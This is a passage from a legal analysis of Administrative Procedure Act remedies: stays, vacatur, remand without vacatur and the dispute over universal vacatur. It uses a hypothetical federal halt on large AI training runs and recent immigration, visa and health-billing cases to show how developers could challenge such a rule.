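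An official who applies a cancelled rule does not disobey an order, so contempt is not immediately available, but the judge can still enforce the judgment. USCIS gave no guidance on how it would comply with the June 5 ruling and asked for clarification. On June 11 McConnell ruled that the policies were void and gave the government 24 hours to report on its compliance, according to Wolfsdorf Rosenthal's *DORCAS on Appeal* (2026). That second order required officials to act, and they could have faced contempt for ignoring it.

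USCIS complied the next day. In *Court Order on Hold Policies* (2026), it strongly disagreed with the ruling but promised to follow it, and it treated the policies as cancelled for all applicants, whether or not they belonged to one of the unions. Similarly, if A cancelled the halt and prosecutors then charged B with training above the threshold, B could answer that the threshold no longer existed.

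Vacatur does not require an agency to act, however. McConnell later stressed that he had not required USCIS to decide any application by a particular date. Within weeks of his ruling, other applicants won preliminary injunctions in their own cases, including one for 25 plaintiffs in Ohio and another, granted in part, for 137 in California. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, one technology company employee's work authorization was due to end on July 19. He and his co-plaintiff won an injunction on June 15.

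Whether vacatur lets A start training depends on where the permit requirement comes from. If Commerce created it in the rule, vacatur removes it and A can start. If Congress required permits and Commerce stopped issuing them, vacating the freeze still leaves A waiting for a permit. A would then need a further order under another part of section 706, which lets courts compel action an agency has unlawfully withheld.

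Vacatur also normally revives the rule that the cancelled one replaced. If the sample halt had replaced a milder licensing rule, A and B would both have to comply with that rule again after vacatur.

### Review on the agency's record

Suppose A sues and the judge refuses a section 705 stay. Commerce then files the administrative record, which contains the material it considered in writing the rule. The judge normally decides from that record without a trial.

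Commerce has to defend the halt with the reasons it gave at the time. If it chose the threshold because larger models might help someone make biological weapons, its lawyers may elaborate on that reason but can't replace it with another, such as cyberattacks. A, however, can add evidence about its own losses, because the judge needs it to decide standing and remedies.

This rule was an obstacle for USCIS when it asked McConnell to stay his judgment. The agency submitted a new statement from its deputy director about the unreliable identity documents of ten "high-risk" countries. The judge pointed out that three of them (Ethiopia, Liberia and Pakistan) were not among the 39 countries (*Dorcas International Institute of Rhode Island v. USCIS*, U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, 2026).

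The record can also cast doubt on whether the agency's stated reason is the real one. USCIS had called the pause necessary for national security, but it exempted athletes coming to the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics, along with their coaches and close relatives, and later exempted doctors. McConnell concluded that the security reason was a pretext, partly because of these exceptions and partly because of hostile public statements about immigrants. If Commerce called every run above the threshold dangerous but exempted one politically connected developer, A would have a similar argument.

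Winning vacatur takes time even without a trial. Twenty states sued over a new $100,000 payment for skilled-worker visas on December 12, 2025, and won vacatur on June 8, 2026. An AI developer could lose a whole generation of models in six months, so the section 705 stay is especially important.

### Cancelling part of a halt

A judge who finds one part of the rule unlawful can cancel that part and leave the rest in force. The sample halt has a computing threshold, a permit process and duties for cloud companies. If Commerce had power over developers but not cloud companies, the judge could cancel only the cloud provisions. Developers with their own data centers would gain little from that ruling.

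When a court vacates part of a rule, the rest can stand if it is severable. Judges generally ask whether the agency would have adopted the remaining provisions alone and whether those provisions can work without the vacated part. Commerce would probably state in the rule that it intends each part to survive if a court vacates another. Such a clause helps the government, but it can't save a permit process that makes no sense without the threshold.

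The legal defect also affects how much of the rule a court cancels. McConnell found that the negative-factor policy violated a ban on nationality discrimination in green card and work permit decisions, but that the ban did not cover asylum or citizenship applications. He cancelled the whole policy anyway because USCIS's reasoning was arbitrary throughout. A should therefore challenge both Commerce's power and its reasoning.

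On August 14, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit suspended part of the vacatur in *Dorcas International Institute of Rhode Island v. USCIS* (2026). The suspension covered only the re-examination of benefits already granted, and the rest of the judgment stayed in force. The judges did not explain why they treated that policy differently. One possible reason is that a re-examination changes nobody's status until it ends. If an AI halt also told Commerce staff to re-examine existing permits, that instruction might remain in effect longer than the ban on training.

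### Leaving an unlawful halt in force

A judge can also find the rule unlawful, send it back to the agency for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. This is called remand without vacatur. Some lawyers think the word "shall" in section 706 forbids it. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and lower courts generally accept the practice in limited circumstances.

The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a dispute over the fees that the commission charged to companies it regulated. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., weighed two things:

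- how serious the defect is, and so how much doubt there is that the agency made the right choice;
- how disruptive it would be to cancel the rule when the agency might soon adopt it again.

The court left the fees in place. The commission had explained them badly but might well be able to justify them, and vacatur would have forced it to refund money it might never recover.

Remand without vacatur leaves both A and B under the halt, and it can last a long time. In 2008 the same court found deep flaws in a federal rule on air pollution that crossed state lines. It first vacated the rule, then changed its mind and left it in place to preserve the environmental benefits until the agency could replace it. The replacement took effect in 2015. If a judge is inclined to leave an AI halt in force, A should at least ask for a deadline.

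### The training run that cannot be undone

Commerce would rely heavily on the disruption vacatur would cause. A judge who wrongly left the halt in force for three months would delay A's model by three months, but a judge who wrongly lifted it might let A finish a dangerous model, and no later order could undo the consequences. Vacatur would also free all five large developers at once, and each would have a reason to hurry before a corrected halt took effect. An injunction for A alone would carry less of that risk.

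A's best reply depends on how long the training run takes. If the run needs four months and Commerce can correct the rule in six weeks, the government can stop the run before the model is finished. A could also distinguish training from release, since it can keep a finished model on its own servers or delete it, but nobody can recall a published model. It could promise the judge not to release the model before Commerce has reconsidered the rule. None of this would help much if the government feared that a foreign state would steal the model, or that the model would cause harm inside A's own systems.

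Judges also expect evidence of the danger. USCIS argued that without the pause it might grant benefits before it discovered a security problem. Judge McConnell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island called this harm speculative. The government had waited two weeks to file its "emergency" request and could not identify any harm in the month since decisions had resumed. McConnell was deciding whether to suspend his judgment during the appeal, a different test from *Allied-Signal*, but a judge weighing disruption would look for similar proof. The comparison does not entirely favor A, because a mistaken immigration decision usually affects one applicant at a time, while a dangerous model could harm many people at once. A judge might therefore accept a lower probability of harm in an AI case.

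The outcome would probably depend on what was wrong with the rule. If Commerce had no power to impose a halt, it could not fix the rule with a better explanation, and leaving the rule in force would mean enforcing a ban that Congress never authorized. A judge would probably cancel the rule, perhaps with a delay of a few weeks so that the government could appeal. But if Commerce had the power and explained the threshold badly, and the record contained credible evidence of danger, the judge might well leave the halt in force, and A would be unable to train despite winning its case.

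### A corrected halt

Vacatur cancels a particular rule but does not reduce the agency's powers. In a 2020 case about immigrants who came to the country as children, the Supreme Court explained that an agency that loses can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. So if Commerce lost because it explained its rule poorly, it could impose the same threshold again.

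A new rule normally requires public notice and comment, which takes months. The health department accepted stricter conditions when it gave up its drug rebate pilot. If it tries again, it must publish a new notice, take comments and wait at least 90 days after announcing which manufacturers it has approved, according to *HHS to drop 340B rebate pilot after court rulings* in Becker's Hospital Review. Under similar terms, developers would have several months to train models before a corrected halt could take effect.

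Commerce would probably not agree to that if it thought the runs were dangerous. The APA lets agencies skip notice and comment for "good cause" or when a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. Commerce could invoke either exception to issue a corrected halt much sooner, although A could challenge that choice too.

The *Dorcas* plaintiffs worried that USCIS would bring back the policies under another name. McConnell held that this possibility did not justify an injunction, since the plaintiffs could sue again. He also thought the declaratory judgment would help them, because it binds the government in later disputes with the same parties over substantially identical policies. The judge in the Anthropic case saw the risk differently and ordered an injunction as well as vacatur, but she was dealing with an administration that had already retaliated against one company.

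Vacatur frees A and B equally, but only A has a declaratory judgment to use against the next version of the halt. For B, this is the main weakness of relying on A's victory.

### Other broad rulings since CASA

Courts have also cancelled agency measures that carried out a President's decision. In September 2025, President Trump proclaimed that employers must pay $100,000 with each petition for an H-1B visa, which is for skilled foreign workers. The Homeland Security and State departments took ten actions to put this into effect, including issuing a new fee schedule and answers to common questions. A judge in Massachusetts treated the ten actions as one policy and cancelled it entirely. He found that Congress had not clearly given the executive the power to demand such a payment.

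In *State of California v. Mullin* (July 24, 2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused to suspend that ruling. The government had argued that the agencies' actions had no legal effect of their own because the President had set the payment, but also that every day without those actions let in more foreign workers. The court found these positions hard to reconcile.

If a President signed the sample halt and left Commerce to carry it out through forms, guidance and website notices, A could cite this case to challenge all of them together. But the First Circuit decided only whether to suspend the ruling, and it held that the government had not made a strong enough argument. It could still decide the appeal differently.

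*Abramowitz v. Lake* benefited employees rather than companies. The Trump administration had tried to dismantle Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster. In August 2025, Judge Royce Lamberth barred officials from removing its director, Michael Abramowitz, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks US Officials From Firing Voice of America Director* (2025). In March 2026, Lamberth ruled that officials had unlawfully given Kari Lake control of the parent agency. The ruling voided her actions as its acting head, including a directive to lay off hundreds of people and the cancellation of an office lease, according to Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026).

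Ten days later Lamberth held the dismantling itself unlawful and ordered more than 1,000 employees reinstated (Lucas, 2026, *Judge Slaps Down Trump-Lake VOA Shake-Up, Orders 1,000+ Employees Reinstated*). That order went further than vacatur because it required officials to take people back. The case also shows that a court can invalidate a measure because of who adopted it. If the official who signed the sample halt had no right to the office, A could challenge the halt without arguing about AI.

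These rulings are good precedents for developers, but the drug, immigration and visa cases all come from courts in New England, where the First Circuit has been receptive to broad relief under the APA. A San Francisco company that sued in its home city would be in the Ninth Circuit, which has been less consistent.

### Narrower orders and refusals

In July 2025, three weeks after CASA, the Ninth Circuit narrowed a section 705 stay in *Immigrant Defenders Law Center v. Noem*. A district judge had stayed a policy that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico while their cases continued. The appeals court limited the stay to current and future clients of the legal organization that had sued. Dlugoleski (2026), a lawyer for a conservation group, notes that the judges found CASA's complete-relief principle a useful guide on the facts of the case, but did not hold that CASA governs section 705.

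Under that approach, a section 705 stay might protect only A. B might have to wait for the final judgment, when the judge could still cancel the rule for everyone.

The Ninth Circuit did not apply the approach strictly. In August 2025, in a dispute over temporary protected status for Venezuelans, it said CASA had not addressed the proper scope of relief under the APA, according to Blank Rome's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*. The Supreme Court has since vacated a Ninth Circuit decision in the same dispute, as Law360's *Justices Vacate 9th Circ. Ruling On Noem's TPS Authority* reported, so developers could not safely rely on it.

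A judge can also refuse a stay. A Massachusetts judge temporarily protected asylum seekers who had missed a fee payment but declined to halt a one-year limit on work permits for people with temporary protected status, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Deport Asylum Seekers Over Unpaid Fees*. In what appears to be the same dispute, immigrant groups asked the First Circuit for a section 705 stay. They dropped the appeal after the government extended the permits, according to Law360's *TPS Groups Drop Appeal Over One-Year Work Permit Cap*. Commerce could similarly end a developer's case by granting the developer a permit.

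Congress can bar courts from hearing most APA challenges to a halt. A lower court had postponed the end of protected status for Haitians, according to Executive Functions (2026). On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court let the administration end that status for both Haitians and Syrians because a statute bars courts from reviewing such decisions, except on constitutional grounds. A similar provision in an AI statute would rule out section 705 stays and vacatur for most claims, even if Commerce had explained the halt badly.

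A provision that bars only injunctions might be less effective. One immigration statute sharply limits lower courts' power to enjoin the operation of certain deportation laws. A judge nevertheless issued a final judgment setting aside the policy on deportations to third countries, and the First Circuit affirmed it, though the Supreme Court has let the deportations resume for now. The immigrants' lawyers defended the judgment before the justices by arguing that the statute does not prohibit vacatur (Adams, Kang and colleagues, in *Opposition to Application to Stay*). If Congress barred injunctions against an AI halt without mentioning vacatur, A could make the same argument.

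## Whether the APA lets a court cancel a rule for everyone

Vacatur frees developer B, which did not sue, only if the APA lets a court cancel a rule for everyone, a remedy lawyers call universal vacatur. Under the government's alternative, the judgment would protect developer A but leave the rule in force for B, so a win under the APA would be no broader than an injunction after CASA.

The disagreement is about rules. Nobody disputes that a court can relieve one firm of an order addressed to it, but a rule binds every developer above the threshold, so a court that cancels it for one developer also frees the others.

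The Justice Department has argued against universal vacatur under presidents of both parties. In November 2022, President Biden's solicitor general, Elizabeth Prelogar, made this argument to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Texas*, a case about immigration enforcement priorities. Chief Justice Roberts called her position "fairly radical" and inconsistent with established practice, according to Blank Rome. The Court decided the case on standing and did not resolve the vacatur dispute (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

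Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, questioned whether courts have this power at all in a separate opinion in that case. Justice Kavanaugh defended it a year later in *Corner Post*, the case about the deadline for suing. In August 2026 Judge James Ho restated the argument against universal vacatur in a concurrence to *Texas Medical Association v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The government has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

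### The meaning of "set aside"

Section 706(2) requires a court to "hold unlawful and set aside agency action, findings, and conclusions" that break the law. John Harrison, a law professor whom both Gorsuch and Ho rely on, reads "set aside" as an instruction to disregard the unlawful rule when deciding the case at hand, as a judge would disregard an unconstitutional statute. On his reading, the court gives the plaintiff whatever judgment follows, but officials may keep applying the rule to people who did not sue.

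Several features of the statute support this reading. Section 706 is titled "Scope of review", which suggests that it governs how courts judge agency decisions, not what remedies they can grant. The phrase "set aside" also applies to an agency's findings. A judge who rejects Commerce's finding that large models are dangerous decides the case without relying on it, but does not remove it from the department's files. Section 706 also applies in enforcement cases. If prosecutors charged A over an unlicensed training run and the judge found the rule unlawful, A would go free, but nobody would expect the acquittal to cancel the rule for B.

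Kavanaugh answered by pointing to how lawyers used "set aside" in 1946. When an appeals court sets aside a trial court's judgment, that judgment no longer exists. A standard legal dictionary of 1933 defined the phrase as cancelling, annulling or revoking. Congress had also applied it to agency orders long before the APA. A 1906 railroad law, for example, provided for suits to "enjoin, set aside, annul, or suspend" orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

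The comparison with judgments gives defenders of vacatur only limited support, because a judgment normally binds two sides and an appeals court that cancels it frees only them. They have a better argument in the APA's definition of "agency action", which includes both rules and orders. If setting aside an order means cancelling it, setting aside a rule should mean cancelling it too, and that frees more people only because the rule bound more people.

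Section 705 also helps the defenders, because it lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency action. A rule normally has one effective date, and it would be strange if a court could postpone the sample halt for everyone during the case but cancel it only for A at the end. Opponents can reply that section 705 allows relief only to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. In its 1946 report on the bill, a House committee expected that such relief would normally, if not always, go only to those who had sued. This supports a narrow view of stays, though the committee was not describing final judgments.

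The defenders have a somewhat stronger case on the wording alone. Harrison's reading fits the word "findings", but it gives "set aside" a weaker meaning than lawyers of the time usually did.

### The remedies in section 703

Opponents also argue that the APA deals with remedies in section 703. That section lets a challenger bring "any applicable form of legal action" and mentions declaratory judgments, injunctions and habeas corpus (which prisoners use to challenge their detention), but not vacatur. Gorsuch found it hard to see why Congress would list most remedies there and put the most powerful one in a later section about the scope of review.

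The list is not complete, however, because the word "including" introduces it. It also names types of lawsuit, and the type of lawsuit does not always determine what the judge may order. Section 703 sends challengers first to any special review procedure Congress has created for their subject. Many of those procedures, such as the Hobbs Act petition available against some agencies, end with a court setting the agency's action aside.

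The first paragraph of section 706, which requires courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld, also looks like a remedy. If Congress put that power in a section on the scope of review, it could have put vacatur there too. An opponent would say that courts compel agencies through mandatory injunctions, which section 703 lists, while nothing in that list cancels a rule.

Neither section settles the question. The argument from section 703 works only if Congress organized the APA very neatly, but the 1946 statute covers a lot of ground in a few short provisions.

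### What Congress inherited in 1946

A third argument against vacatur relies on the same tradition as the decision in CASA. Courts of equity gave relief to the parties before them, and Gorsuch thought Congress would not have abandoned that practice without saying so plainly. If Congress meant to overthrow it with two words in section 706, he wrote, it "chose an obscure way to do it". He borrowed the point from Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit, who had called party-by-party judgments a "bedrock practice".

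CASA's reasoning does not simply carry over to the APA, though it makes this argument look stronger. The majority asked what remedies the Judiciary Act of 1789 had authorized. The APA is a separate statute, and Congress can create remedies that the English Court of Chancery never granted. A court therefore has to decide what remedies Congress authorized in 1946, when it already had decades of experience with federal agencies.

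The legal scholar Mila Sohoni argues that broad relief against regulations was familiar by then. *Columbia Broadcasting System v. United States* (1942) supports her. The Federal Communications Commission had adopted regulations under which it would refuse licenses to radio stations with certain network contracts. CBS sued to have the regulations set aside, and the Supreme Court allowed the suit to go forward. The case shows that lawyers already thought a court could set aside a regulation before anyone had enforced it. But it doesn't prove that a court would have cancelled the regulations for every network, because the justices upheld them in a related case the next year.

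There are few clear examples from the period of courts canceling a rule for everyone, because agencies in 1946 worked mostly through orders in individual cases. Suits against rules before enforcement became routine only after a Supreme Court decision in 1967. Many members of Congress may never have considered whether one company's victory should cancel a rule for its competitors.

Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, avoids some of this difficulty in his defense of vacatur by putting more weight on how courts have developed the APA since 1946. Under that approach, a lawyer does not need to prove that Congress foresaw universal vacatur, as long as courts have long read the statute to allow it and Congress has not overridden that reading.

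### How much the practice counts

Courts have long vacated agency rules. At the argument in *United States v. Texas*, Chief Justice Roberts said that the D.C. Circuit and other appeals courts vacate agency action all the time. Roberts, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Jackson had all been judges on the D.C. Circuit. Kavanaugh wrote in *Corner Post* that the Supreme Court had repeatedly affirmed decisions vacating agency rules.

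Opponents of vacatur can argue that a court does not settle a question by assuming an answer nobody has challenged. The CASA majority discounted earlier broad injunctions for this reason. For most of the APA's history the government did not challenge vacatur either, so many of the old vacatur cases have the same weakness.

Ending vacatur would still be a much larger change than ending universal injunctions. Universal injunctions were rare before this century, and a court that gave them up could fall back on ordinary injunctions. Vacatur has been the normal result of a successful APA suit for decades. Congress has repeatedly amended the laws that govern these suits without objecting to it, and the D.C. Circuit reviews national environmental rules assuming its judgments will apply nationwide. A justice who cares about settled expectations would need a stronger reason to end vacatur than CASA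 required for universal injunctions.

### Plaintiffs whom the rule does not bind

Kavanaugh's most practical argument concerned people whom a rule harms but does not regulate. Corner Post, the plaintiff in his case, was a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota. It thought a Federal Reserve rule set too high a limit on the fees merchants pay when customers use debit cards. The rule restricted what banks could receive and did not require Corner Post to do anything. An order forbidding the Federal Reserve to enforce the rule against Corner Post would have been useless to the store, which needed the court to cancel the rule.

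The same problem would arise under the sample halt, which does not regulate chip makers but would reduce their sales. A chip maker that sued might well have standing, because in 2025 the Supreme Court allowed fuel producers to challenge a vehicle emissions policy even though it regulated carmakers. An injunction protecting the chip maker from enforcement would achieve nothing, since the halt already lets it sell chips. Its injury would end only when its customers, who include developers A to E, can train models again.

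Without vacatur, a judge might order Commerce not to enforce the halt against anyone who would buy chips from the plaintiff chip maker. Because the industry relies on very few chip makers, this injunction could protect nearly every developer, which would recreate universal relief in a more awkward form. Or the judge could decide that the injury was too indirect and refuse to act, which would leave the chip maker with a right to sue but no useful remedy.

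Kavanaugh thought the government's position would close the courts to many such plaintiffs, including competitors, workers and neighbors of regulated businesses. Opponents of vacatur have no complete answer to this. They can say some injuries have no remedy, or accept vacatur for these plaintiffs and oppose it for everyone else.

### The limits of judicial power

The constitutional argument goes further than the others because Congress could not overcome it by writing a clearer statute. In a Fifth Circuit concurrence, Ho argued that Article III lets federal courts settle disputes between opposing parties, not supervise the executive in general. A court that cancels the halt for B decides the rights of a company that did not ask for relief.

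Ho also thought universal vacatur had the same practical faults as universal injunctions, including the incentive for plaintiffs to look for a friendly judge. He quoted Levin's remark that vacatur can have roughly the same effects as a nationwide injunction, although Levin supports vacatur.

Defenders reply that Article III requires A to have an injury that the court can repair, and cancelling the rule repairs it. B benefits because there is no longer a rule to enforce, but B has won no judgment and cannot ask the court to hold an official in contempt. The Article III argument would also apply to the many other statutes in which Congress has told courts to set aside agency action, including the laws on railroads, broadcasting and air pollution. If the Constitution limited relief to the parties, judges would have misapplied those laws for generations, and Congress could not restore the older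 practice.

Adam Zimmerman, a law professor at the University of Southern California, found signs in CASA that a majority would uphold universal vacatur. Bloomberg Government's *Top Court’s Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* quotes his view that the justices rejected the government's constitutional argument and so left room for Congress to authorize broad relief. That overstates the ruling, since footnote 4 took no view on Article III. But the majority relied on an old statute when it could have relied on the Constitution, which is at least mildly encouraging for defenders of universal vacatur.

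### A vacatur that the government wanted

The Justice Department does not always resist vacatur. *Bonus 259* (Vladeck, 2026) describes a suit that Texas brought against the department on June 22, 2026, over a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges temporarily shelve some deportation cases. Texas filed in Wichita Falls, where the case was certain to go to Chief Judge Reed O'Connor. Within hours, Texas and the department jointly asked him to rule for Texas. He did so the same day, cancelling the rule nationwide and permanently forbidding the department to adopt anything like it.

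Both sides gave up their right to appeal. Three cities and a legal services provider tried to intervene to defend the rule, but O'Connor held that they had no standing. On October 27 the Supreme Court denied their emergency application in one sentence, with no noted dissent. Vladeck objects that federal courts should not approve deals between parties who are not really opponents.

The justices gave no reasons, so we can learn little about section 706 from their order. But the episode weakens the government's claim that courts lack the power to order universal vacatur, since its lawyers had joined a request that led to a universal vacatur less than four months before they asked the Supreme Court to forbid the practice. It is also a better example of Ho's constitutional concern than the one he used, because the agency in an ordinary APA case at least argues for its rule, and here the government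 did not.

An AI halt could end in the same way. A new administration that disliked the halt could repeal the rule through notice and comment, which takes months. It could also wait for a developer or a sympathetic state to sue, then agree to a judgment that would free every developer the same day. Supporters of the halt would struggle to intervene, and an injunction like O'Connor's could stop a later administration from bringing the halt back.

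### Vacatur only where complete relief needs it

A middle view accepts that section 706 lets a court cancel a rule, but only when the plaintiff's own injury requires it. Under this view, *CASA*'s complete-relief principle would apply to vacatur as well as to injunctions. The Ninth Circuit came close to this view when it narrowed the section 705 stay in *Immigrant Defenders*.

The middle view has some support in the statute. Section 702 preserves a court's power to deny relief on any appropriate "legal or equitable ground". Judges already use similar discretion when they remand a rule without vacatur. If they may decline to vacate a rule for anyone, they can arguably also vacate it for some people but not others.

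The middle view's weak point is the word "vacate." A cancelled rule does not exist, so a rule "vacated for A" is really a rule that officials may not enforce against A, which is an injunction or a declaration. Both Harrison and Kavanaugh give "set aside" a single meaning. Under the middle view, "set aside" would have its normal meaning of "cancel" but allow cancellation only for certain plaintiffs, and nothing in section 706 makes that distinction.

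Applying it to the sample halt would also give odd results. A judge would probably refuse to cancel the whole rule at A's request, just as A could not demand an injunction freeing its rivals. A chip maker, which the halt does not bind, might get the whole rule cancelled because nothing less would help it. The chip maker would then have a stronger remedy than A, so any well-advised developer would look for a supplier willing to sue with it.

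Whether a court cancels the rule for everyone could depend on how the halt is designed. Suppose Commerce set a national limit on computing and divided it among developers at auction. If A won the right to ignore the limit, officials would have to decide whether its computing still counted against everyone else's share. A judge might conclude that the scheme could not work with A outside it and cancel the whole rule. That argument is much weaker under the sample halt, which applies a threshold to each run.

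### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

*Texas Medical Association* arose from the No Surprises Act, which protects patients from unexpected bills when a hospital or doctor is outside their insurer's network. The insurer and the provider settle the payment between themselves, usually starting from the median rate in the insurer's contracts for the same service in the same region.

In 2021 three federal departments adopted a rule on how insurers calculate the median of their contracted rates. Insurers had to count every rate in their contracts, including rates for services that a doctor never performed. Doctors had no reason to negotiate these "ghost rates", and some were close to zero, which pulled the median down. The rule also left out bonus payments. A doctors' association, a hospital, a physician and several air ambulance companies sued, and a federal judge in Texas vacated the parts they challenged.

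A panel of the Fifth Circuit reversed him, but all 17 judges of the court then reheard the case. On August 11, 2026, the full court held that the ghost rates and the treatment of bonuses were unlawful, but upheld the exclusion of one-off agreements, such as those for a single air ambulance flight.

The government had asked the court to reconsider whether universal vacatur is lawful. Nine judges, a bare majority, joined the passage on remedy. They reaffirmed that vacatur is the APA's "default remedy" in their circuit, relying mainly on *Cargill v. Garland* (2023), and did not answer the arguments about sections 703 and 706 in any detail. Six other judges thought that, if the rule was unlawful, the case should go back to the trial judge without vacatur.

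The agencies and insurers had warned that cancelling the rule would cause serious disruption, because insurers would need considerable time to calculate new medians and patients might lose their protection from surprise bills in the meantime. The majority replied that the APA contains no "too-big-to-vacate principle", so an agency cannot keep an unlawful rule just because its mistake is so large that correcting it would be disruptive. The majority also noted that the agencies could let insurers use the old figures until new ones were ready, as they had done during the appeal.

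A developer challenging an AI halt would quote the first part of that answer, but the second part would help it less. The surprise-billing law stayed in force after the court cancelled parts of the rule, so officials could soften the change by choosing when to enforce the law. If Commerce created the sample halt by rule, vacatur would leave no ban to enforce, so officials could not use enforcement discretion to keep developers from training during a transition. A judge who feared the consequences would have to delay the judgment or leave the rule in place.

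Ho agreed with the result despite his doubts. He accepted that the circuit's precedent contradicted his view and that his colleagues were not currently interested in changing it, so his concurrence reads as an argument to the Supreme Court.

Texas and other Republican-led states also filed a brief in *Texas Medical Association v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), formally supporting neither side but defending vacatur. They have reason to defend it, because Republican-led states had used the remedy against Biden administration rules and may want it again under a future Democratic president. Their position also means that the government cannot present vacatur as a tool of its political opponents.

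### The petition to the Supreme Court

The government filed its petition, No. 26-491, on October 14, 2026. According to Supreme Court Report, the government asks whether section 706(2) lets courts cancel an unlawful rule for everyone "and, if so, in what circumstances". With that last phrase, it invites the justices to adopt something like the middle view if they will not abolish universal vacatur.

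The plaintiffs' response was due on November 13. The next day, Reuters' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges again* (2026) described the appeal as an attempt to limit a power that *CASA* had left alone. The Court does not appear to have accepted or refused the case by early December. If it accepts by about mid-January 2027, it would normally hear argument in the spring and decide by early summer. A later grant would probably push the decision to late 2027 or 2028.

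A statistical model on Supreme Court Report estimated a 76 percent chance that the justices would take the case, compared with about 4 percent for similar petitions generally. The model uses factors such as whether the government filed the petition, but does not account for the merits of the legal argument. The estimate is still plausible because the petition concerns a remedy that federal courts use constantly, and three justices have already said that the objections to it deserve careful consideration.

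The outcome is harder to predict. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett have expressed doubts about universal vacatur. Kavanaugh has defended it, and Roberts sounded hostile to the government's position at oral argument in 2022. The three dissenters in CASA favored broad relief there and would probably favor it here. That suggests a majority for some form of vacatur, though Roberts's remarks are weak evidence of how he would vote. Levin, who supports universal vacatur, told Bloomberg Government after CASA that the Court would not tolerate a substitute for universal injunctions that plaintiffs could get by pleading their claims a little differently.

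The facts of the case may make a sweeping decision less likely. The rule regulated insurers, but the main plaintiffs are doctors and other providers whose payments depended on it, so an order not to enforce the rule against the doctors would do nothing. The government might propose that insurers calculate one median for the plaintiffs and another for everyone else, but that would be cumbersome. The justices could decide only that these plaintiffs need vacatur. The doctors would then win, but A, whom the sample halt regulates directly, would learn very little from the decision.

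Until the Supreme Court rules, whether a court can cancel a rule for everyone depends on where the developer sues. The Fifth Circuit's precedent is very favorable to a developer challenging the halt. A company based in California would need some connection with Texas to sue there, within the Fifth Circuit, such as a data center where it had planned to do the halted training run.

### Three outcomes for the sample halt

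If the Supreme Court upholds universal vacatur, a win by A against a Commerce rule frees B, C, D, E and every small developer at once. If the Court declines to hear the case, lower courts could still vacate rules for everyone, but there would be no national precedent. The government would then have more reason to impose the halt another way, such as by asking Congress for a statutory ban, having the President set the threshold himself, or using the export control law.

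If the Court rejects universal vacatur, A's judgment would protect only A and the suppliers it needs for its run. B would have to bring its own suit, join a class or belong to a trade association that wins. The administrative law scholar Aditya Bamzai says in Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026) that agencies could then keep enforcing a rule against everyone but the plaintiffs, potentially for years. Even a one-year delay could make an AI developer's planned model obsolete before the developer can train it.

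If the justices based that decision only on reading "set aside" to mean "disregard", Congress could restore universal vacatur by amending the APA. It could also write the remedy into a new AI statute, and a halt reviewed under that statute might still be cancelled for everyone. A decision based on Article III would rule out both options. The petition does not cover section 705, but if the Court held that judges cannot cancel a rule for B at the end of a case, it would be unlikely to let them suspend the rule for B at the beginning.

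If the Court adopts the middle view, the scope of relief depends on who sues and how the halt works. If A sued alone over the permit requirement, it would probably win protection only for itself. A chip maker might win vacatur that frees all five large developers if it could show lost sales and persuade the judge that no narrower order would restore them. Commerce could try to prevent that by offering compensation or arguing that exempting a few customers would make up the loss. The early litigation would then be largely about sales contracts and delivery schedules, and B's freedom to train could depend on how many developers the chip maker needs as customers.

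## Suits brought by states

States brought two of the three citizenship lawsuits behind *CASA*. After that decision, two federal appeals courts upheld nationwide injunctions because they found that nothing narrower would repair the states' own losses. If a state could win a similar injunction against an AI halt, developer B could train without suing, joining a class or waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on vacatur. But the state would have to show that the halt injures the state itself, and the injuries easiest to prove would support only narrow relief.

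### A state's own rights

A state cannot sue the federal government simply because a policy hurts its residents. Lawyers call a suit on residents' behalf *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), Massachusetts challenged federal grants for the health of mothers and babies. The Supreme Court accepted that a state may sometimes sue to protect its citizens, but said that the United States, not the state, represents them in their relations with the federal government.

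A century later, in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court applied this rule to Texas, which had challenged a federal law on the adoption and foster care of Native American children. Texas argued that the law's placement preferences discriminated against non-Indian families. But a state has no equal protection rights of its own, and Texas could not assert those families' rights for them. Texas also complained of costs, but those came from parts of the law other than the preferences.

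California therefore could not challenge the sample halt on the ground that many Californians work for AI companies or want better models. It also could not use the cost of one part of the halt to challenge another. If the halt required a state university to keep records of its computing, that cost might let California challenge the record-keeping duty, but not the ban on large runs.

A state also has fewer arguments than a developer. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Court held that a state has no due process rights against the federal government. California could still argue that the Commerce Department lacked the power to impose the halt or explained it badly, but a developer would have to bring any claim that Commerce had denied developers a hearing.

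The government argued that the states in the citizenship suits were really suing on behalf of their residents. Gould (2025) rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit in *State of Washington v. Trump* because Washington, Arizona, Illinois and Oregon had alleged financial losses of their own. A state challenging an AI halt would also need a financial loss of its own.

### Injuries from strongest to weakest

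A state has its best case if the halt stops the state's own training run. If a state university has reserved chips for a run above the threshold and cannot get a permit, the halt restricts the university directly, just as it restricts developer A. However, a threshold aimed at the largest developers may be far above any run a university can afford. A research plan without a budget would not persuade a judge that the injury is imminent.

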